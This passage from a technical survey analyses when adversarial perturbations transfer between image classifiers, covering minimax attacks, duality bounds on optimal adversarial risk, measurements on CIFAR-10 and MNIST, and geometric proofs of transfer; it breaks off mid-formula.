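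Pydi and Jog solve such problems by proposing an attack and a classifier and checking that the resulting bounds match. Here the attacker can subtract u from every + input and add u to every − input, which moves the two centres from ±2u to ±u. The best classifier on the shifted data predicts +1 when u·x > 0, with error Q(1) ≈ 0.159, so every classifier has at least that much error under this attack.

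If the attacker chooses after seeing this classifier, it can lower u·x by at most 1 for a + input and raise it by at most 1 for a − input, so the classifier's adversarial risk is also Q(2−1) = Q(1). The two bounds match, so V ≈ 0.159, the attack is minimax and the classifier is optimal. Without an attacker, the classifier's error is Q(2) ≈ 0.023. Frank derives the same attack for one-dimensional normal distributions, where it shifts each centre by ε towards the other.

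Strong duality also holds for the exponential loss. On the shifted data, the best score is f*(x) = u·x, with an expected loss of e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.607. On the original data, an attacker who chooses second can multiply the loss of f* at each input by e, so the expected loss is again e^(−1/2).

A tilted linear classifier predicts +1 when w·x > 0, where w is a unit vector at angle θ to u. Its error is Q(2cos θ) without an attack, Q(cos θ) under the minimax attack, and Q(2cos θ − 1) under the best response to this classifier.

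| Tilt of the classifier | Error without attack | Error under the minimax attack | Error under the worst attack | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.023 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0 |
| 20° | 0.030 | 0.174 | 0.190 | 0.031 |
| 60° | 0.159 | 0.309 | 0.500 | 0.341 |

At 20°, the minimax attack comes within 0.016 of the worst error, about half the shortfall that the bound allows. At 60°, the shortfall is 0.191 and the bound allows 0.341, so the bound hardly restricts the result. The attack still almost doubles the error of the 60° classifier, but the bound does not prove this because the classifier's error already equals V without an attack.

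An attack computed on a poor classifier transfers less well. The best response to the 60° classifier moves each input by 1 along w instead of u. It causes an error of Q(1.5) ≈ 0.067 against the untilted classifier, less than half the error the minimax attack causes.

Even an attack computed on the optimal classifier can transfer badly. Suppose the attacker moves an input only when this creates a new error, and moves it just across the boundary u·x = 0. The optimal classifier's error is then 0.159, the same as under the minimax attack, so this attack is also a best response to the optimal classifier. But the 20° classifier's error is only about 0.086, because its boundary crosses the first one at an angle and about half of the moved inputs land where it still labels them correctly. This error is below V, the lowest error any classifier can have under a minimax attack.

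An attacker who maximises the exponential loss of f*(x) = u·x avoids this problem. The loss keeps rising after an input has crossed the boundary, so the attacker uses the whole budget and arrives at the minimax attack. PGD on f* would therefore find it. This result depends on the shape of f*, since a function with flat regions, such as the constant function in Example 1, has other best responses.

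### When the same inputs fool both classifiers

A minimax attack can make two classifiers fail on different inputs, as in Example 1. The following derivation uses strong duality to show when this can happen.

At a point where the attacked inputs have label +1 with probability η*, the less likely label costs |2η*−1| more in expected error than the more likely one. An optimal classifier f* always chooses a more likely label on the attacked data, so

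r(g, a*) − V = ∫_D |2η*−1| dP* ≤ δ,

where D is the set of points at which g and f* disagree. If η* is always at least α away from 1/2, for some α > 0, the two classifiers disagree on at most δ/(2α) of the attacked inputs. With α = 1/4 and δ = 0.01, that is at most 2% of them. Wherever they agree, the attack fools either both or neither. If η* equals 1/2, as it does at 0.75 in Example 1, disagreement costs nothing and the bound permits any amount of it.

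In the Gaussian case, η* is close to 1/2 only near the boundary u·x = 0. Under the minimax attack, the 20° classifier mislabels about 83% of the perturbed inputs that the untilted classifier mislabels, and the 60° classifier mislabels about 61%. These rates include inputs that the classifiers also mislabel without an attack.

Frank reports a related condition from earlier work, that the optimal classifier is "unique up to degeneracy". This means that any two optimal classifiers can exchange labels at any subset of the points where they disagree and still be optimal. It requires some minimax attack that leaves no attacked inputs at points where the two labels are equally likely. Example 1 fails the condition because a classifier that predicts + between 0.5 and 0.6 and above 1 combines decisions of f and g but has an adversarial risk of 1. The Gaussian case meets the condition as long as ε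 is less than 2, the norm of μ. With a larger budget, the attacker can make the two classes identical, and then any fixed classifier has an error of 1/2.

### From surrogate loss to classification error

Adversarial training lowers a surrogate loss, so a practitioner is more likely to know that a network's surrogate risk is near V_φ than that its adversarial risk is near V, and the first does not always imply the second. Frank and Niles-Weed adapt a counterexample from Meunier and colleagues in which both classes are uniform on the same ball and the attacker's budget equals the ball's diameter. The function g equals 1/n at the centre and −1/n everywhere else. The attacker can move any negative input to the centre and any positive input off it, so the adversarial risk of g is 1, although V is 1/2.

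With the exponential loss and n = 100, however, the adversarial surrogate risk of g is e^0.01 ≈ 1.01, and the minimum is 1. Leaving the inputs unchanged is a minimax attack here, since the labels are equally likely at every point. Under this attack, the surrogate loss of g is within about 0.01 of its maximum, as the bound requires, but its error is only 1/2, while the worst attack causes an error of 1.

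Frank and Niles-Weed prove that a loss avoids this failure on every data distribution exactly when

inf_α ½[φ(α) + φ(−α)] < φ(0).

The condition requires that, when both labels are equally likely, a score of 0 must have a higher expected loss than some other score. No convex loss has this property, which rules out the exponential loss and the logistic loss common in training. The ρ-margin loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and falls linearly to 0 as the margin of a right answer grows to ρ, has it. For this loss, they prove R^ε(g) − V ≤ R_φ^ε(g) − V_φ, so a practitioner can use the gap in surrogate risk directly as δ in the transfer bound.

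Frank extends such bounds to other losses. If some optimal attack for φ keeps η* at least α away from 1/2, then

R^ε(g) − V ≤ (3+√5)/2 · [R_φ^ε(g) − V_φ] / [φ(0) − C*_φ(½−α)],

provided that the denominator is positive. In her example with label probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, α is 1/4. For the exponential loss, the denominator is then about 0.134 and the whole factor about 19.5, so a surrogate gap of 0.01 guarantees an adversarial risk within about 0.2 of V. V itself is only 0.25 there, so the resulting transfer guarantee is weak. Frank notes that the constant (3+√5)/2, about 2.6, may not be the best possible.

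For convex losses, she also proves a bound that does not require η* to stay at least a fixed distance from 1/2. It applies whenever the optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy, and weakens as more of the attacked data lies near η* = 1/2. In her one-dimensional Gaussian example, the bound weakens as the budget approaches half the distance between the centres and fails when the budget reaches that value.

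An attacker loses little by using a surrogate loss, unlike a defender. Frank proves that any attack that maximises R̄_φ also maximises R̄, its counterpart for the error count, so a minimax attack for the surrogate loss is also a minimax attack for classification error. The result must exclude degenerate losses, since every attack is optimal under the constant loss φ = 0. It does apply to the exponential loss, although minimising that loss can mislead the defender.

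However, a minimax attack for the error count is not always a minimax attack for the exponential loss. Suppose that every input lies at the same point, and that three quarters have label −1 and one quarter label +1. An attacker who leaves the inputs in place guarantees an error of 1/4 and an exponential loss of 0.87. An attacker who moves two thirds of the −1 inputs to an empty point nearby still guarantees an error of 1/4, but an exponential loss of just 0.5, so this second attack is minimax only for the error count.

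### More than two classes

Duality also provides lower bounds for more than two classes. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) derives dual problems for this setting and shows that the solution for the error count also gives a lower bound on the adversarial risk of a model trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for networks with many classes.

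If the classifiers are deterministic, however, the two values of the game can differ, so the transfer bound needs a correction. A minimax attack can then fall short by δ plus the gap between the two values. In the earlier triangle example, that gap is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.

A small change in the data can also change the optimal risk abruptly. In an example from *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026), an attacker can barely bring three equally likely classes together at one point, and the optimal adversarial risk is 2/3. If the third class lies slightly too far away to interact with the others, the risk falls to 1/3. A minimax attack for the first distribution would send the third class to a meeting point that is out of reach in the second.

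## How much the guarantee says on real data

A minimax attack guarantees an error of at least V against every classifier, so the guarantee is weak when V is small. When V is 0, every permitted attack is a minimax attack, including leaving the inputs unchanged, so the minimax criterion can't distinguish between them. On common image datasets, the measured V is 0 at the usual ℓ∞ budgets.

### Measured values of V

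Two groups measured V in 2019, treating a finite set of images as the whole data distribution. With n images in each of two classes, the formula V = ½(1 − D_ε) becomes

V = m/(2n),

where m is the number of pairs at most 2ε apart in the best matching of the two classes. V therefore rises above 0 when ε reaches half the distance between the two closest images of different classes. It is still tiny at that budget. With 2,000 images per class, a single pair gives V = 1/4,000.

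Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, used images from the training sets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey-scale pictures of clothing. Pydi and Jog also included SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Both groups reported similar results for other pairs of classes.

| | Bhagoji and colleagues | Pydi and Jog |
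|---|---|---|
| Classes | 3 and 7 (in CIFAR-10, cats and horses) | 3 and 5 (in CIFAR-10, cats and dogs) |
| Images per class | 2,000 | 5,000 for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN |
| V in the ℓ∞ norm | Almost always 0 on all three datasets, but 1/2 at a budget of 0.5 | 0 on CIFAR-10 for budgets as high as 40/255 |
| V in the ℓ2 norm | Reaches 1/2 at a much larger budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two | 0 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 3 |

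For CIFAR-10, V therefore becomes positive only at some budget above 40/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and above 3 in the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ figure means that every cat image differs from every dog image by more than 80/255 in at least one colour value. This is a weak requirement, because each image has 3,072 colour values and only one has to differ by that much. Two MNIST digits are usually even further apart, since most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so V is 1/2.

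### Trained networks at the same budgets

The usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, a fifth of the budget at which Pydi and Jog still found V = 0. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly under attack. It uses a standard set of attacks, AutoAttack, and also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular network. In a copy of its CIFAR-10 table from about 2024, the top network had a robust accuracy of 71.07% and an accuracy of 93.27% on unperturbed images, after training with 50 million additional synthetic images. The copy appears in *Initial Query*, a prompt that asks a language model to extract figures from the table.

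This network therefore failed on 28.93% of the test images under attack. If V is 0, the minimax theorem does not guarantee any of these errors. Newer networks may have raised the record, but even one with a robust accuracy of 80% would fail on a fifth of the images, and the theorem would still not guarantee any of those failures.

When V comes from training images and robust accuracy from test images, the difference could reflect poor generalisation to new images. Bhagoji and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring both on the same data. They adversarially trained a small network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a larger one on CIFAR-10, and attacked them with PGD in the ℓ2 norm. The networks' error exceeded V by more as the budget grew, and the difference was largest on CIFAR-10. The true difference may be larger, because a stronger attack might find more errors.

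Adversarial training stopped converging at a budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and only 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Bhagoji and colleagues think this is because too many perturbed images then lie close to the boundary. But Pydi and Jog's result shows that some classifier makes no errors on their CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 3, twice the budget at which training failed. Pydi and Jog used cats and dogs, which are unlikely to be easier to tell apart than the cats and horses Bhagoji and colleagues used.

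### Whether a sample understates V

Pydi and Jog warn that V may be higher for the true distribution than for a sample. For any fixed classifier, the average adversarial risk over random samples equals the true adversarial risk. But the best classifier can differ from sample to sample, so the average V over samples is at most the true V.

The shortfall can be as large as possible when inputs have many coordinates. Bhagoji and colleagues solved the case of two normally distributed classes, N(μ, I) and N(−μ, I), with an ℓ∞ budget. The attacker shrinks each coordinate of μ by up to ε, which removes any feature of strength ε or less. Suppose there are 3,072 coordinates, each with a mean of 0.04 in one class and −0.04 in the other. Without an attacker, the best classifier adds up the coordinates and errs about 1.3% of the time. With a budget of 0.04, the attacker can make the two classes identical,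 so V = 1/2. Yet in a sample of 5,000 inputs per class, the closest two inputs from different classes would be about 3.9 apart in ℓ∞ distance. The sample V would therefore stay at 0 until the budget reached almost 2, nearly fifty times the budget at which the true V reaches its maximum.

A measured V of 0 is therefore weak evidence that the true V is 0. People can still recognise photographs after a change of 8/255, which is a better reason to expect a small V for them. V is the minimum over all classifiers, including one that labels images as a person would. The choice of budget assumes that such a change never alters the correct label. If that is true and few of the original images are ambiguous, a classifier that labels every reachable image correctly has an adversarial risk near 0. In the example with normal distributions, by contrast, nobody could recover the label after the attack.

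Pydi and Jog tried to get closer to the true distribution by replacing each image with a cloud of noisy copies, where the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ. Training on such copies is common. The clouds of the two classes overlap, and when σ was half the mean distance between images of different classes, the lower bound on V for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 3 rose from 0 to 0.25.

A rough calculation shows how much noise this takes. For two clouds whose centres are a distance D apart, V = Q((D/2 − ε)/σ). If every pair of images were at the mean distance, σ would equal D/2 and V would be Q(1 − ε/σ). For V to equal 0.25 when ε is 3, σ must be about 9, although pixel values run only from 0 to 1. The same formula gives an error of Q(1) ≈ 0.16 without an attacker, so the noise alone accounts for nearly two thirds of the 0.25. With σ = 0.25, which is still strong noise for an image,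 the formula gives practically 0 at the same distance. So 0.25 is a valid bound for extremely noisy images, but it doesn't show that V is close to 0.25 for ordinary photographs.

### More classes and other losses

The measurements above involve two classes, while RobustBench uses all ten. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extended the calculation to any number of classes. Let q be the probability that a randomised classifier labels a given image correctly under the worst perturbation. If the attacker can move several images with different labels to the same point, their values of q add up to at most 1. The highest average q that satisfies all these limits is 1 − V, where V now covers randomised classifiers too.

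More classes can raise V. In the earlier triangle example, the attacker could bring any two of three equally likely inputs together, and V for randomised classifiers was 1/2. If all three could meet at one point, V would be 2/3. On benchmark datasets, Dai and colleagues found a much larger gap between adversarially trained networks and the optimum with more than two classes than with two. Part of this difference may reflect the wider range of possible errors, since always predicting the same label gives an error of 1/2 with two equally common classes and 9/10 with ten.

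But adding classes cannot raise V above 0 if images with different labels are always too far apart for the attacker to move any two of them to the same point. Three images can meet at one point only if every two of them can, so every q can still equal 1. This is probably the case for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, since both groups found similar results for the other pairs of classes they tried.

Changing the loss does not help either. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* derives the corresponding minimum for cross-entropy by keeping the same limits on q and minimising the average of −log q. If no two images with different labels can meet, every q can again equal 1, and the minimum is −log 1 = 0. The bounds for cross-entropy and for the error count therefore become positive at the same budget, and only beyond it do their values differ. For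 two equally likely images with different labels that can meet, the minimum cross-entropy is log 2 ≈ 0.69 and the minimum error is 1/2. The higher value for cross-entropy doesn't mean that the attacker can force more misclassifications.

The paper's image experiment used 50 MNIST images of each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. The bound for cross-entropy was higher than the one for the error count, as expected. Considering only pairs or triples of images that could meet, instead of all four digits at once, made little difference at small budgets. Dai and colleagues also found that ignoring larger groups still got them close to the optimum at the budgets used in practice.

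### Networks as a restricted family

V is defined for a defender who can use any classifier. Networks with a fixed architecture form a smaller family, and Dai and colleagues point out that the optimum within a smaller family is never lower. A given type of network might therefore be unable to classify a set of images robustly even if V = 0.

Meunier and colleagues' theorem gives such a family its own transfer guarantee, with the adversarial risk of the family's best mixture in place of V. In Example 2, V is 0, but the guaranteed error for the family consisting of c₁ and c₂ is 1/4. If every network of a certain type shared an unavoidable weakness, one attack could exploit it in all of them.

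This would be weaker than the original theorem, because the attack would depend on the family and might have no effect on other classifiers. It also requires a lower bound on the error of every mixture in the family, which the leaderboard does not provide. The leaderboard's 28.93% is the error of one trained network, and the same architecture with different weights, or a mixture of several networks, might do much better. A separate question is whether the networks cannot classify robustly or training fails to find the right weights, and this is easier to study when the best classifier is known.

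### Images with a known optimal classifier

Richardson and Weiss (2020) created such a setting in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*. They fitted a probability model to each class of real images and then sampled new images from the models. Each model combines many normal distributions, each concentrated near a low-dimensional plane in the space of images. The probability of any image under each model is easy to compute, so the classifier with the lowest ordinary risk is known exactly. It chooses the class whose model gives the image the higher probability. They made 15 pairs of classes, 12 from photographs of faces (such as smiling and not smiling) and 3 from MNIST digits. The optimal classifier was close to 100% accurate on every pair.

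This classifier's robustness depends on how the classes vary. Suppose that the normal distributions within each class are well separated, and that both classes have the same small variance σ² in the directions that lead away from their planes. Let d be the smallest distance between a plane of one class and a plane of the other. Richardson and Weiss proved that as σ approaches 0, no perturbation shorter than d/2 changes the classifier's decision for almost every image, regardless of the number of pixels. Roughly, this is because the classifier chooses the nearest plane, almost every image lies on a plane of its own class, and a perturbation can change the image's distance to any plane by no more than the perturbation's length.

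The optimal classifier, meaning the one with the lowest ordinary risk, can be fragile if one class hardly varies in a direction where the other varies a lot. A tiny step in that direction makes an image extremely unlikely under the first class but not under the second. Richardson and Weiss produced this asymmetry by adding a widely spread component to each class. For male and female faces, the average ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool the optimal classifier was 3.3 in the symmetric version and 0.9 in the asymmetric one. Another classifier may make a few more ordinary errors but have a much lower adversarial risk, as f(x) = x − 1 did in the first invented example, so the 0.9 figure does not show that V is high on the asymmetric data.

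The symmetric datasets matter most here because their optimal classifier is robust, which means that V is small for the distribution itself and not just for a sample. Richardson and Weiss trained convolutional networks, the standard type for images, on all 15. Every network was accurate but vulnerable. They also trained a linear support vector machine and one with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which allows curved boundaries. The average perturbations that fooled each classifier on the smiling dataset were as follows.

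| Classifier | Average ℓ2 size of a successful perturbation |
|---|---|
| Optimal classifier | 3.14 |
| RBF support vector machine | 2.23 |
| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.58 |

For the face images, perturbations averaging less than 1.5 were almost invisible, while those averaging around 3 visibly changed the picture. Neither wider and deeper networks nor networks trained on up to a million images were more robust. Adversarial training produced a robust network at only one of the settings tried, and that network was much less accurate than the optimal classifier or the RBF machine.

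Richardson and Weiss conclude that the training method is at fault in these cases, not the data or the number of dimensions. The RBF machine supports this conclusion, since it learned a fairly robust classifier from the same images. However, the evidence for its robustness is that particular attacks failed, while a theorem supports the robustness of the optimal classifier. The experiments also do not show whether some unusual setting of a convolutional network's weights would be both accurate and robust.

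The ranking was similar on real images. Fooling the RBF machine took larger perturbations than fooling the convolutional network, both on five face attributes and on ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. On CIFAR-10, the RBF machine's accuracy on unperturbed images was about 7% lower, so that comparison reflects lower accuracy as well as robustness. The synthetic datasets are stronger evidence because their optimal classifier is both accurate and robust, although the sampled images are somewhat blurred and simpler than real photographs.

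A perturbation of size 0.86 that fools the network is usually far too small to fool the optimal classifier. It exploits a mistake that the network learned, so it can transfer only to classifiers that learned a similar mistake.

### Which errors the theorem can account for

The true V for CIFAR-10 is unknown, so the table below uses hypothetical values to show how large V would have to be for the guarantee to matter. It applies the bounds from the previous section to the network with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, assuming that AutoAttack found the worst perturbations and, as before, that V covers randomised classifiers.

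| If V were | Guaranteed share of the network's worst-case error | Guaranteed error beyond its 6.73% without attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 17% | 0 |
| 0.10 | 35% | 3.3 percentage points |
| 0.20 | 69% | 13.3 percentage points |

V would explain much of the damage only if it were well above the network's ordinary error. The guarantee covers an even smaller share of the damage for a network without adversarial training, because that network's adversarial risk is further from V. Most early transfer experiments used such networks.

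The theorem can explain shared errors where the budget lets the attacker make the classes hard to tell apart, as with MNIST at large ℓ2 budgets. No architecture or training method can avoid those errors. The theorem cannot explain why perturbations of 8/255 transfer between CIFAR-10 networks if V is close to 0 at that budget, as the evidence suggests. In that case the networks, like c₁ and c₂ in Example 2, make mistakes that a better classifier would avoid. Whether one perturbation fools two networks depends on how similar their mistakes are, which V does not measure.

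## Proofs of transfer from the geometry of the data

Some proofs of transfer start from the shape of the data, or from the shape of the region that a classifier assigns to each label, and use neither V nor the minimax theorem. They can apply to classifiers that are far from robust. Each proof requires the two classifiers to have something in common, but what they must share varies from proof to proof.

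### Accurate classifiers on smooth data

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that each image is g(z), where g is a generator and z is a latent vector of d independent standard normal numbers. The generator must be smooth, so that nearby latent vectors give similar images. In the simplest case, ‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ L‖z − z′‖ for some constant L.

Let f and h be two classifiers that disagree on at most a share δ of the images. (Here δ measures disagreement, not excess adversarial risk as before.) Two classifiers with an ordinary risk of at most δ/2 each meet this condition. For a budget ε, the share of images at which a single perturbation changes both predictions is then at least

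1 − √(π/2) · e^(−(ε/L)²/2) − 2δ,

provided that f gives no label to more than ½ − δ of the images.

The proof relies on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a set contains half of the probability of a standard normal distribution in any number of dimensions, then the points within distance t of the set have at least the probability that a one-dimensional standard normal variable is below t. For t = 2, this probability is 97.7%.

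1. Choose a label i. Let A be the set of latent vectors whose images neither f nor h labels i. Since f gives this label to at most ½ − δ of the images and h differs from f on at most δ, A has a probability of at least 1/2.
2. Almost every latent vector therefore lies within t = ε/L of A, including most of those whose images both classifiers label i.
3. Move from such a vector z to a nearby z′ in A. The image changes by at most Lt = ε, and neither classifier labels the new image i, so both predictions have changed.
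4. Add up the shares for all labels and subtract the images on which f and h disagreed from the start. Each of these was counted under two labels, so the cost is 2δ.

The formula gives the following guarantees.

| Budget | δ = 0 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 24% | 14% | none |
| 2L | 83% | 73% | 43% |
| 3L | 99% | 89% | 59% |

Whether 2L is a small change depends on the generator. Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that their average norm equals that of the latent vectors, which is at least √(d−1). If L = 1, a perturbation of size 2L is about 20% of the average image norm for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000.

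The condition on label shares excludes classifiers with two classes unless δ = 0, because the two shares add up to 1. Fawzi and colleagues say the condition only simplifies the statement, and applying the isoperimetric inequality directly covers this case. If f gives each label to half of the images, and δ = 0.05 and ε = 2L, then at least 89% of the images have a shared perturbation.

The proof shows that a shared perturbation exists, but an attacker who has only f can't identify it from the proof. Fawzi and colleagues call the perturbation "classifier-agnostic", but step 3 uses both f and h to choose z′.

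The smoothness assumption makes almost every classifier fragile, not just f and h. If a classifier gives two different labels within the budget of an input, at least one of them differs from the true label, so the input counts towards the adversarial risk. By the same isoperimetric argument, any classifier that gives each label to at most half of the images has an adversarial risk of at least 0.83 at a budget of 2L. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that gives one label to more than half of the images is wrong on at least 40% of all images. V is therefore at least 0.4 at this budget. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the evidence suggests that V is near 0, so the theorem can't guarantee much transfer there.

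The bound also applies to people who label images. Fawzi and colleagues therefore conclude that if people resist small perturbations, a smooth generator with many latent dimensions cannot describe natural images.

They estimated their bound for a single classifier by fitting a generator with d = 100 to CIFAR-10. According to this estimate, perturbations of up to 10% of the average image norm change any classifier's prediction on at least a quarter of the images. Perturbations of only 0.02% to 0.2%, 50 to 500 times smaller, were enough to fool the networks they tested. The bound for shared perturbations cannot be smaller than the one for a single classifier, so the theorem does little to explain the tiny perturbations that fool real networks.

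### Directions computed from the data

An attacker who cannot see the target classifier can still use the data to choose a direction for the perturbation. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues shift every input towards the mean of the other class. This shift is the minimax attack in the earlier example with two Gaussian classes.

Let μ be half the difference between the two class means, and suppose the labels are equally likely. For a linear classifier w·x + b, the average score in favour of the true label is w·μ. Shifting every input by μ towards the other class lowers this average to zero. If w·μ is positive, a slightly longer shift makes the average negative, so the classifier must misclassify some inputs.

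To extend the argument, Tramèr and colleagues write other classifiers as w·φ(x) + b, where φ turns the input into a list of features. For a quadratic model, the features are products of pairs of pixel values. For a network, they are the outputs of the layer before the last. The shift in the input also moves the features. Let α be how far they move towards the other class's mean, in units of half the distance between the feature means. Let β be the sideways movement in the same units, and let Δ be the cosine of the angle between w and the difference of the feature means. The theorem guarantees some misclassified inputs if Δ is much larger than the classifier's error rate and

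E[α] ≥ 1 + ((1−Δ)/Δ) · E|β|.

The factor (1−Δ)/Δ is too small. A unit vector with cosine Δ to one direction can have a cosine as high as √(1−Δ²) to a perpendicular direction, so the factor should be √(1−Δ²)/Δ. For the paper's trained quadratic model, Δ was 0.51, and the correction raises the factor from 0.96 to 1.69. The finding that this model and a fully connected network meet the condition would need rechecking with the larger factor. The correction does not affect the linear case, because β is zero there.

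Tramèr and colleagues measured the effect of the shift experimentally, so the result does not depend on the theorem. They trained four classifiers to distinguish the MNIST digits 3 and 7, and shifted the test images by an ℓ2 distance of 4. The digits remained easy to recognise, although some images showed a faint trace of the other digit.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy after the shift |
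|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The convolutional network did not meet even the original condition, but it still misclassified 24% of the shifted images. The shift also worked on a malware dataset, where changing fewer than 10 of each program's 1,000 yes-or-no features cut accuracy from over 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a network.

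For linear classifiers, Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, found a direction that works on every training input. Let T be a training set that some linear classifier labels without error. Let w* be the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary of the support vector machine for T, and let γ* be the distance from that boundary to the nearest training input. Then w* = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, a weighted sum of the training inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ, where αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. For any linear classifier that labels all of T correctly,

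w·w* = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ) = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > 0.

The second equality holds because the terms with b add up to zero, and the sum is positive because the classifier classifies every xᵢ correctly. Moving + inputs along −w* and − inputs along w* therefore steadily lowers the score for the true label. If the attacker moves an input far enough, every such classifier changes its prediction, no matter how it was trained.

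The theorem sets no limit on how far the attacker has to move the inputs. Charles and colleagues show that a shift just over 1/Σαᵢ, which equals γ*, makes each classifier misclassify at least one training input. No constant distance is enough for all training inputs and all classifiers that separate T, although they claim that one is. Suppose T has + inputs at (0, 1) and (10, 1) and a − input at (0, −1). Then w* points straight up and γ* = 1. The classifier that predicts + when x₁ + 0.1x₂ > 0 classifies all three correctly, but the attacker has to move (10, 1) down by more than 101 to change its prediction. Replacing 0.1 with a smaller positive number makes the required distance as large as we like.

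Charles and colleagues also treat two linear classifiers trained on separate random samples of n inputs each. Suppose each classifier labels at least a share 1 − ρ of its own sample correctly with a score of at least 1, its weight vector has norm at most B, and all inputs have norm at most R. They also assume that the two training runs are independent. With probability at least 1 − 4/n², one direction then works on both classifiers for at least

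(1−2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

inputs from each sample. For n = 10,000, ρ = 0.05 and BR = 10, this is about 58% of each sample. But the proof computes the direction from the inputs that both classifiers label correctly, so the attacker would need the target's answers to find it.

### Networks with a convex region

The result for networks covers a narrow class. Each network has one hidden layer of any width and computes

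f(x) = Σ vᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

All the output weights vᵢ must be non-negative. The network predicts + when f(x) exceeds a positive threshold (or zero, if every vᵢ is 1) and − otherwise. It must label every input in T correctly, but it can be trained in any way. Charles and colleagues prove that a single direction then works on all such networks, at every − input the network labels correctly, including inputs outside T.

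The region that such a network labels − is convex, because f is a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights. Choose any − input x₋ and any + input x₊ from T, and let the direction be x₊ − x₋. If a ray stays inside a closed convex region, so does every ray in the same direction from any other point of the region. The ray from x₋ through x₊ leaves the region, so rays in the same direction from all other − inputs leave it too.

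This is a weak form of transfer. At x₋, adding the full perturbation x₊ − x₋ produces x₊, which is a member of the other class. The theorem also doesn't cover + inputs, and ordinary training doesn't keep output weights non-negative. With weights of both signs, the − region need not be convex and the argument fails.

The same direction works at the − inputs of linear classifiers, whose regions are also convex, but the direction w* need not work on these networks. A corrected version of an example by Charles and colleagues has + inputs at (−1, 1) and (1, 1) and a − input at (0, −1), so w* points straight up. The network

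f(x) = max(0, x₁ − x₂/4 − 1/2) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂/4 − 1/2)

predicts + when f(x) > 0 and labels all three inputs correctly. As the − input moves up, both terms stay at zero, so the prediction never changes. In experiments on MNIST, perturbations computed on linear support vector machines were only slightly more harmful to neural networks than random noise, while perturbations computed on the networks harmed the support vector machines much more than noise did.

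### A dataset on which transfer fails

Tramèr and colleagues also tested the broader hypothesis that adversarial examples transfer between any two models that have low error and are both vulnerable to such examples. They refuted it with an altered version of the 3-versus-7 task. On the original images, perturbations of ℓ2 size 4 transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. They then changed two pixels at the centre of every image, giving them opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s.

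The product of the two centre pixels reveals the label perfectly. A quadratic model can use this product, but a linear model cannot, because neither pixel is informative by itself. After training on the altered images, the linear model was still vulnerable to the usual perturbations. An attacker could fool the quadratic model by changing whether the centre pixels had the same sign. Neither kind of perturbation transferred to the other model.

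Applying both perturbations together fooled both models, so a shared perturbation existed, as in Fawzi and colleagues' theorem. But an attacker with only one of the models had no reason to find it. The dataset is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset has this property.

The researchers measured how many attack directions two networks share on ordinary MNIST. If g is the gradient of the loss at an input, moving a distance ε in a direction with cosine α to g raises the loss by about αε‖g‖. The squared cosines between g and a set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² of these directions can have a cosine of α or more. If a quarter of the largest possible increase is enough to fool the network, up to 16 perpendicular directions can fool it. The researchers constructed such directions, with perturbations of ℓ2 size up to 5,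 and tested them on both networks.

| | Two fully connected networks | Two convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that fooled the source, on average | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Directions that also fooled the target | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random mixtures of the directions that fooled the source | 99% | 80% |
| Random mixtures that fooled the target | 89% | 63% |

The fully connected networks shared more than half of the directions, but the convolutional networks shared only about 15%. Size 5 is also a large perturbation. For logistic regression, an image had to move a distance of only about 4 on average towards the nearest test image of another class to reach the boundary.

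The researchers also measured how far apart two networks' decision boundaries lie. Along the attack direction, the source's boundary was 1.64 away from the input on average, and the target's boundary was 0.32 from the source's. With an adversarially trained target, the gap was 0.63. An attack of size 5 usually crosses both boundaries.

### Perturbations that leave the data manifold

*A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Chen and Liu, 2023) aims to explain why perturbations can transfer even from an inaccurate source. In its manifold attack model, natural inputs lie on a manifold M, a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the input space. Inputs with different labels are more than 2ε apart, so V = 0 and the minimax theorem guarantees no errors.

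Both the source and the target have the form f(x) = s(x)·m(x), with

s(x) = [d(x, B) − d(x, A)] / [d(x, B) + d(x, A)] and m(x) = [ρ − d(x, M)] / [ρ + d(x, M)].

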